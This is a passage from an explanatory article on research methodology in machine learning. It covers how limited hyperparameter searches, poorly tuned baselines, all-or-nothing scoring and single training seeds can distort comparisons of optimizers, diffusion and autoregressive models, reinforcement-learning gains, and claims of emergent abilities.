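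F(y) = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

F(y) is the probability that a random draw gives a loss of y or lower, α is the best attainable loss, and β is the highest loss the formula covers. The exponent contains γ, the effective number of hyperparameters, which can be much smaller than the number a researcher tunes. Random seeds add roughly normal noise to each score, and combining F with this noise gives the "noisy quadratic" distribution.

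The formula also predicts how fast a search improves. The best of k draws is worse than y with probability (1 − F(y))^k, so its typical distance from the best possible loss shrinks as k^(−2/γ). Taking four times as many draws cuts that distance to a sixteenth with one effective hyperparameter (γ = 1), but only to a half with four (γ = 4).

Two equally good methods can therefore look unequal after the same amount of search. Suppose that both can reach the same loss, that random settings give losses up to 0.5 nats above it, and that there is no noise. One method has two effective hyperparameters and the other has four. After 16 draws, the median distance from the best loss is 0.02 nats for the first method and 0.10 for the second, so the first appears to lead by 0.08. After 256 draws, it still leads by about 0.025. The second method needs about 1,700 draws to come within 0.01 nats of its best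 loss. Random search is inefficient at getting that close, but any method with a larger number of effective hyperparameters starts at a disadvantage.

To check whether a search has finished, researchers look for a threshold below which the scores follow the noisy quadratic. If they find none, the search has probably missed the minimum. Lourie, He and Cho tested the noisy quadratic with 1,024 training runs in each of three settings, including a language model with 33 million parameters. The formula worked well across a third to a half of the search space.

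A good fit doesn't prove that the search range was wide enough. Suppose the loss is still falling at the highest learning rate tried. Near that edge the loss changes linearly with the learning rate, and the same geometry makes F proportional to (y − α)^((γ+1)/2). This is the original formula with one extra effective hyperparameter, except that α is now only the best loss inside the range. The scores could therefore pass the test even though a better learning rate lies just outside. The method requires the range to contain the optimum, but researchers have to check that separately by seeing whether their best runs sit near an edge.

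### A test case with a known answer

In 2026, Lourie and colleagues applied the test to the old question of where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network in a steady range. The original 2017 design put them after the step that adds each block's output to its input (post-norm). A 2018 design moved them to the start of each block (pre-norm). A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plenty of training data. The question was largely settled in pre-norm's favor only after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

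The team trained 128 pre-norm configurations at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They also trained 511, 512 and 128 post-norm configurations at those sizes, respectively. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 1,024 at 34 million, so the whole experiment used as much compute as four or five runs at a billion parameters.

Post-norm was harder to tune. Its scores fit the noisy quadratic only very close to the best score, and many of its runs clustered around a second, worse loss. Pre-norm did better across the sizes tested, even though post-norm had four times as many runs at the two smaller sizes.

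For larger models, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually wins if the two designs have different irreducible losses, but pre-norm stays ahead if they have the same one. These runs can't settle which is true because their losses are too far above the irreducible loss to estimate it reliably. Independent samples of runs from the same experiment gave very different estimates. The team chose pre-norm, partly because a design that is hard to tune is worse in practice even if its theoretical best is better. They already knew which design the field had chosen, so this case is weaker evidence than a correct prediction on an open question.

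### Search spaces that support opposite conclusions

More runs help only if the search includes the right settings. Cooper, Lu and colleagues showed this with two optimizers for an image classifier in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021). They first repeated a well-known experiment in which stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient directly, beat Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately. That experiment tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they also tuned one of those settings, ε, the optimizers reached essentially the same accuracy.

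Adam's formula suggests why. At each step it changes a parameter by

η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The default ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. If ε is much larger than √v, the step becomes roughly (η/ε) · m, which is SGD with momentum, a standard version of SGD that averages recent gradients. A wide enough search over η and ε therefore contains settings at which Adam nearly reproduces this form of SGD, so its best result can't be much worse. The original search left those settings out.

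Confidence intervals didn't reveal the problem in either experiment, because repeated runs measure only the noise within the chosen search space. Cooper's team proposed a stricter standard, based on an imaginary demon who wants to mislead us and may choose any allowed search space and random seeds within a fixed amount of computing time. If the demon could produce results supporting "SGD beats Adam" and also results supporting the opposite, we should accept neither conclusion. The team formalized this standard in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and proved that a modified random search meets it. Using this search protects researchers from drawing contradictory conclusions within the time limit, but the conclusion they draw could still be false.

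Language modeling has had similar reversals. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) compared LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, with newer designs that had reportedly overtaken them. The LSTMs performed better once hyperparameters were controlled for.

The problem also affects linguists who train different kinds of language models to compare which grammatical patterns each one learns, often with a single, arbitrary configuration per model. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, repeated three such studies while varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some conclusions about the models' linguistic abilities and even reversed the ranking of models. A difference that looks like a built-in tendency of one kind of model may come from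 its learning rate. Ning, Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting how much the results vary across configurations, so that readers can see whether a ranking depends on one choice.

### Faster optimizers and weak baselines

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Many papers have proposed replacements that they claim are 1.4 to 2 times as fast, usually meaning that AdamW needs that many times as much training to reach the same loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that much of this advantage came from badly tuned baselines. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many papers reported for a new optimizer.

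Wen's team tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, since even similar ones can need very different settings. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated this until nothing improved. The models had 130 to 520 million parameters and were trained on one to eight times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. To measure speed, the team fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against training data at each model size and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match each of the other optimizers.

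No rival optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best group, which includes Muon and Soap, transforms gradients with matrices instead of adjusting each parameter separately. These optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, a real gain but smaller than advertised. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup from Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1 times, and Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

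The decline with size is less certain than the effect of tuning. Under Chinchilla's published law, 10% more data lowers the loss by only about 0.0075 nats for a 1.2-billion-parameter model already trained on 193 billion tokens, the longest run at that size. The team mostly predicted good settings for models of this size from smaller ones. A full search for AdamW showed that the predicted settings were within 0.003 nats of the best, but 0.003 nats is two-fifths of the gain from 10% more data. If the predictions were a little worse for Muon, they could account for some of the decline. The team's fitted laws also put Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that size is nearly six times the largest model they trained.

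The ranking also changed with the amount of data. Muon led at one to four times Chinchilla's ratio, but Soap and another matrix optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. At 16 times, Soap beat Muon at both model sizes tested. Researchers who stopped at Chinchilla's ratio would have recommended the wrong optimizer for a small model trained on much more data. Rankings also flipped during training, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross as the learning rate comes down. Wen's team therefore advises comparing only finished runs.

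*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), from the same month, ranked the optimizers differently, putting two non-matrix optimizers, AdEMAMix and Mars, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. The benchmark did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most about 100,000 tokens, where gradients are noisy and optimizers that average out noise do well. Wen's team used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. For larger models, the benchmark kept most settings from its small ones and retuned mainly the learning rate, trying 0.001 to 0.002, whereas Wen's team found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for models with 520 million parameters. This explanation comes from one side, and only a joint sweep over batch size and learning rate would confirm it.

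### Diffusion models and repeated text

Ordinary language models, called autoregressive, predict the next token. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. An earlier study by Nie and colleagues, in which models saw each piece of text only once, estimated that diffusion models need about 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

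In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models to compare them when text is scarce. They used 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens and up to 800 epochs, or passes through the data. With 100 million tokens and a single epoch, the autoregressive model was far ahead, with a loss of 7.07 against the diffusion model's 10.65. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 epochs, then began to overfit, memorizing its training text and getting worse on new text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was still improving.

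In Prabhudesai's fit, the compute at which diffusion catches up with autoregressive models is proportional to U^2.174, where U is the number of distinct tokens, so ten times as much distinct text requires about 150 times the compute. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found the same pattern in billion-parameter models, each trained on 96 billion tokens including repeats. Diffusion overtook when the models repeated a small set of text many times. With more distinct text, the crossover came later, until it no longer happened before training ended. We can't tell from the runs without a crossover whether diffusion would have overtaken with more training.

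Stopping too early may not be the only problem with this comparison, because Prabhudesai's team also used a weight decay of 0.1 for every model. Weight decay limits overfitting, and 0.1 is a common default for models that see each text once. The team tried two other remedies for overfitting on autoregressive models, randomly dropping attention weights and hiding input tokens, but neither helped. They concluded that diffusion models benefit from learning to predict tokens in many different orders.

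*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) tested autoregressive models with weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Each increase helped, so the best value was at the edge of the range. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, searched much higher and found the best values at 0.8 to 1.6 for the sizes they used to compare the two kinds of models. They trained on 100 million distinct tokens and got these losses on new text:

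| Model and weight decay | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, 0.8 to 1.6 | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Autoregressive, 0.8 to 1.6 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |

With the default weight decay, diffusion models have a lower loss than autoregressive models at every size, as Prabhudesai's team found, but the ranking reverses at every size with the higher values. Extending the number of epochs had already reversed the ranking once, in favor of diffusion.

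The last two rows don't prove that autoregressive models are better, because the tuning now favors them. Xu's team tuned the autoregressive models' epochs, learning rate and weight decay together, but gave the diffusion models the same weight decay and left their other settings at Prabhudesai's values. The rows also compare an exact loss for autoregressive models with an upper bound for diffusion models, whose true loss may be lower.

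*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the bound matters. It scores the same diffusion models with the bound and with an exact method that follows the order in which the model reveals tokens when generating text. At 10^20 operations, the fitted curves for the two scores differ by about 0.05 nats. That is more than the autoregressive lead in Xu's largest models (0.02) and almost as much as the lead in the middle ones (0.06), but only about half the lead in the smallest (0.11). Wang's models saw each text once, so the correction could differ for repeated text. Xu and colleagues reasonably call the two kinds of models comparable.

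Prabhudesai's finding that diffusion models tolerate far more repetition still holds, at least in comparison with autoregressive models that use ordinary weight decay. The broader claim that diffusion models beat autoregressive models when text is scarce does not hold at the sizes Xu's team tested. Masking itself still seems to help. When Xu's team added a masked-text training task to well-tuned autoregressive models, the loss fell by about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion.

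The original factor of 16 for text seen once has also shrunk. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and got 17.8 with the upper bound and 12.8 with the exact score. Newer designs generate text in blocks and use diffusion only within each block. The best of these needed 7.8 times the compute of an autoregressive model with blocks of 32 tokens, and 3.0 times with blocks of 4. Part of that drop is expected, because a model with blocks of one token would be autoregressive. Wang's team also used the same peak learning rate for every size and design, so the remaining gap could change with tuning.

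### One attempt or hundreds

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. It clearly raises the share of problems that models solve on the first attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this advantage lasts when models get more attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

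With one attempt, the reinforcement-trained models did better than the base models, which had not had this training. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

A crossover like this can arise even if training works exactly as intended. In an invented example with two problems, the base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 15.5%. The trained model can never average more than 50% because it never solves the second problem, but the base model passes 50% at eight attempts and reaches 96% at 256. The average at k =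 1 depends mostly on problems that a model solves often, but as k grows, it depends increasingly on problems that the model rarely solves.

Lucky guesses could also produce correct answers when k is large, so Yue's team read the models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared on coding tests, where guessing rarely works.

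Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce but doesn't teach them new ways to reason. Supporters of longer training, notably the ProRL project in 2025, replied that the training itself had stopped too early. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), they hold that prolonged training across diverse domains expands the range of problems a model can solve.

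Training for longer may not be enough to change the result. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, the first-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 steadily fell. More of the same training would presumably have widened the gap with the base model at pass@256, unless the trend reversed. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model as k grew. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a much larger scale would change the result.

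*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) later tracked individual problems through training and found gains that the average conceals. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others were no longer solved, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. A model's pass@256 can therefore fall even as it learns to solve new problems. However, 256 attempts is also a truncated sweep. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some problems will move between "unsolvable" and "solvable" by luck.

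*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly trained models and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning merely sharpens existing abilities when a model has already studied worked solutions to the same problems. That can't fully explain Yue's results, because Yue's mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Many of Yue's crossovers also appeared only at tens or hundreds of attempts, so an advantage at 32 attempts doesn't rule out a crossover at a higher number.

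Most studies compare two models' estimated pass@k curves, which can cross by chance when the set of problems is limited. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* compares both models on the same problems and calculates uncertainty bands that hold jointly for all tested values of k. It interprets a crossover as a sign that training has shifted success from some problems to others, not as proof that the base model sets an absolute ceiling.

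Any such ceiling depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. Yue and colleagues note that with astronomically many attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. A developer who can check answers automatically and run hundreds of attempts may do better with the base model, while someone who will read only one answer should choose the trained model.

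## Are sudden new abilities real jumps or gaps in the measurements?

On an ordinary test, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts usually gets the same score as a model that can never solve it. This is one source of a long dispute about emergent abilities. Some researchers think certain abilities appear suddenly as models grow, while others think the abilities improve gradually and the tests miss the early progress. If abilities do appear suddenly, tests on small models can't show what larger ones will be able to do.

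### Large gaps between model sizes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph, the score stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. Most of the paper's examples used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved problems. One test from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion.

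Each point on these graphs is a separate model, and some model families had very few. Google's PaLM came in three sizes, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each roughly eight times the size of the one before. If a 62-billion-parameter model scores at chance and a 540-billion one scores well above it, the ability may have appeared abruptly at, say, 300 billion or improved steadily between the two sizes.

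PaLM also shows how a sweep that stops at too small a scale can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given one solved example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without such a change. The improvement came between the 62-billion-parameter model, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter model, which used about nine times as much.

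The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A threshold found in one model family therefore doesn't reliably apply to another.

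### All-or-nothing scores and short tests

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. They attributed them mainly to scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer and to tests with too few questions to detect the rare successes of small models.

An answer graded this way earns credit only if every part is right, as with a task of many steps. If the answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, an accuracy of q per token gives a score of q^10.

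| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average wrong tokens | Chance that a 100-item test records zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 91% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 2 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 1 | Practically none |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 | Practically none |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the share of fully correct answers stays low and then climbs quickly. The contrast is sharper on the short test, where the first score usually shows up as zero. The test would need about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of recording even one success at that level. Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If they tend to fall in the same answers, more answers will be entirely right than the table suggests.

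Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a different way, because a model usually scores a point only if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. That probability can rise from 30% to 45% without improving the score if a wrong option still has 50%. This can produce a jump in the average score only if the correct option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size.

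Schaeffer's team tested the explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the GPT-3 family. They first rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. Under this measure, the models improved much more gradually. The team then generated more questions and found that even the small models got some answers entirely right.

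They also examined a hand-made list of emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these appeared under one of two scores, multiple-choice accuracy or exact match with the target text. That figure would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those scores. For a more direct test, they took LaMDA's published outputs on tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy jumped. When they rescored these outputs with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

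Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported examples of emergent abilities were artifacts, not that such abilities are impossible. They also listed a third cause, too few large models. OpenAI offered four GPT-3 sizes for testing at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and neither a new score nor a longer test can show how models between those two sizes would perform.

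### Steep curves can be predictable

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute this reanalysis. They doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, fixing the answer may take only one token change, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer's team switched from a linear to a logarithmic accuracy axis when plotting the results of the longer tests. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 10% to 100% looks no steeper than one from 1% to 10%.

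Both objections are fair if the question is whether models become useful suddenly. Someone who needs correct sums gets little use from a model that gets one digit wrong in each answer. But an ability can rise steeply and still be predictable, and Wei's definition covers only abilities that can't be predicted.

Berti and colleagues also point to four tasks, including translation from French to English, on which the jump remained even with partial credit. Translation is a weak example because its usual score, BLEU, changes sharply with small changes in the error rate per token, as Schaeffer's team found in simulations. BLEU combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match a reference translation, and if there are no matches at one of those lengths, the whole score is zero. Wei's team had also found that on six BIG-Bench tasks with reported jumps, the loss on the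 correct answers improved while the usual scores were still flat. They noted that this did not explain why those scores jumped, or allow anyone to predict when they would.

To see whether a steep rise could have been predicted, we need a formula. Schaeffer's team assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. For an answer of T tokens, this gives

accuracy = exp(−T·(c/N)^a)

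where c and a are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line:

ln(−ln accuracy) = ln T + a·ln c − a·ln N

A longer answer shifts the line without changing its slope. In a well-known example from a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, quoted in Berti's survey, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts 32% for the largest model. Schaeffer's formula, fitted to the same two scores, predicts 72%, which is much closer to the actual 80%. Because the published scores are rounded, the formula's prediction could lie anywhere between 60% and 83%.

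So even this large jump is roughly what a smooth formula predicts. The match is only weak evidence of smooth improvement, because the formula has two free constants and only one point was left to test it. A model with 50 billion parameters would have been a better test, because the formula predicts an accuracy between 40% and 50% at that size, while an abrupt jump would probably have left it near 8% or 80%.

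### Sampling small models thousands of times

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the all-or-nothing score and measured it more finely. They argued that a smoother score doesn't show when the score people care about will rise. Their method, PassUntil, has a model repeat the same question until it has answered correctly r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates as low as around 1 in 100,000.

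With so few successes, the estimates are rough and, on average, too high. When successes are rare and r is 2, r/K averages about twice the true rate, and the excess is larger when r is 1. The alternative (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias but needs at least two successes. The bias affects the measured and predicted scores alike, so it probably matters less for comparing them than for estimating the rates themselves.

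Hu's team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on up to 20 tokens per parameter. The results lay close to a straight line on a graph of ln(−ln accuracy) against ln N, as the formula requires. They then used the models up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of the largest, fitting the formula both to each test as a whole and to each question separately. For hard questions with too few successes, the question-level fit also used the model's loss on the correct answer.

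| Test | Measured | Predicted from the whole test | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The first row is the team's main result, a prediction within 0.05% of the measured value. The other three question-by-question predictions are off by 2% to 19%. Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emojis, is a standard example of an emergent ability. A test with 100 such questions and one attempt at each would record zero for the largest model about 77% of the time, even though its score fits the trend of the smaller models.

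However, the predictions don't extend far in scale. The largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one down and took about 2.6 times the compute. All its scores are 6% or lower, so it lies before the steep part of the curve. The experiment shows that small models make measurable progress while ordinary tests record zeros, but not that the law holds through the later rise.

Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, accuracy grew faster than the law predicts, by an increasing margin. The curves were still smooth, but a forecast based on the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes even after 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge whether the law held.

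Hu's team proved that if each step of a task follows their law, needing to get every step right can't produce the acceleration, although that requirement is a common explanation for sudden abilities. The hardest step increasingly limits the overall result, so progress slows compared with the law. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the five curves better, but it had more free constants, and the team describes its own check of this idea as superficial.

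PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests. A model that picks at random from four options is right 25% of the time, so repeated sampling soon produces a correct answer whether or not the model can solve the problem.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

Multiple-choice tests provide some of the best evidence against a purely metric-based explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens. This gave them many more data points than the usual comparison of finished models.

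On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to reach a larger model's loss could match its scores.

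Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct option. Both improved markedly below the same threshold. The Brier score also improved before the models reached that threshold, but this need not mean that they were learning the answers. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, so a model can halve its score just by becoming less confident. The probability of the correct option is a better guide here because it averages 25% in both cases.

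All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't explain the threshold on the two exam collections. It may still explain the one on GSM8K, where a model must get the final answer exactly right and Du's team did not try a continuous score. Once the loss was below the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so the evidence is for a long flat stretch followed by a bend, which is enough to make extrapolation from the flat stretch fail. Du's team also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and none did much better than guessing on any of the four datasets. A study of only those models would have found no sign of the rise.

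The value of 2.2 applies to one mixture of English and Chinese text and one tokenizer, so other developers can't use it as a general threshold. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues that suggests why thresholds occur. Gu's team mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain share of biographies, models memorized almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The team's explanation is that models have limited capacity and use it first on whatever text lowers their loss the most. They found a similar transition as model size increased, and both transitions also appeared in the loss on new text, which is a continuous measure.

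### Two clusters of training runs

Nearly all these studies trained each model once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of copies that differed only in the random seed. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs generalizing well to the longer numbers and others failing almost completely.

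The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. Zhao's team concludes that a single run can jump even when the chance of success changes smoothly.

Training only one model at each size can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose training runs at five increasing model sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of success, and that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores zero. The average score rises evenly from 9% to 81%, but a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, and its position depends on luck. In another 41% of cases, a larger model does worse than a smaller one somewhere along the curve. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting values in models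 of different sizes.

The two clusters were still visible when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. This loss changes continuously with the model's probabilities, so the clusters did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. On a second task, which involved counting, the average score fell and then rose as models became wider, because the share of successful runs did the same.

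There was also a real threshold in model size. No runs generalized at the smallest sizes, and successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text.) This threshold was at smaller sizes than the jump in the most common result, so someone who did only one run per size would probably have placed it too high.

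Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao's team approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. With a 10% share, the scores split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or higher. When the share was above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. The larger model consistently reached such scores with a share of only 10%.

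The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the two clusters differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores near zero isn't producing valid answers. The models also began with the same pretrained knowledge in their lower layers, so runs trained from scratch could vary more or in different ways.

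The chance of success can also change suddenly. In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions, and Zhao's team varied the share of training sentences that favored the correct grammatical rule. When that share reached 10%, the average score over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%.

Random variation is a less convincing explanation for Du's results. If luck had determined when a model began to improve on MMLU, the three large models should have started improving at different losses, but all three did so near 2.2. Still, three runs are too few to rule out random variation.

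Comparing many published models cannot replace running more seeds. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that analyzed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. These models came from many families with different training data. If each family improved abruptly at a different size, the average across families would still look gradual.

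### How many tasks scale predictably?

Most of this debate concerns tasks that researchers picked because they seemed to jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. In the predictable case, the score follows

score = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the model's loss on a fixed text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed a curve of this kind closely. The other 28 fell into five groups. On some tasks the scores got worse with scale or changed direction, on others they were very noisy or showed no trend, and on the rest they rose in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate. Only this last group resembles emergence, so the remaining 61% is not the share of tasks with emergent abilities.

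The 39% figure also depends on how the experiments are run. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and one by Magnusson and colleagues, and highlighted three whose trends looked different. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The two studies used different prompts, architectures and numbers of answer choices for this test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was easier to see in Gadre's models, whose losses covered a wider range.

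Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look predictable over a wider range of models. Conversely, a task that follows the formula over the tested range can depart from it later, as Du's four datasets did when performance rose above random guessing.

The text used to measure the loss also matters. When Lourie's team measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset improved sooner on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. A forecast based on loss should therefore state which text the loss was measured on.

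### Which extra measurements test which explanation?

Different kinds of additional data can distinguish between these explanations.

| Possible cause of the jump | What to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No partial credit | No new runs; rescore saved outputs or probabilities | Steady improvement before the jump |
| Successes too rare to detect | More questions, or more samples per question | Small but rising scores where the test recorded zeros |
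| Too few model sizes | Sizes inside the gap | Intermediate scores at intermediate sizes |
| Luck of individual runs | More seeds at sizes near the jump | Two clusters, with a gradually changing share of successes |
| A real threshold | All of the above | A flat continuous score followed by a rise at the same point in nearly every seed |

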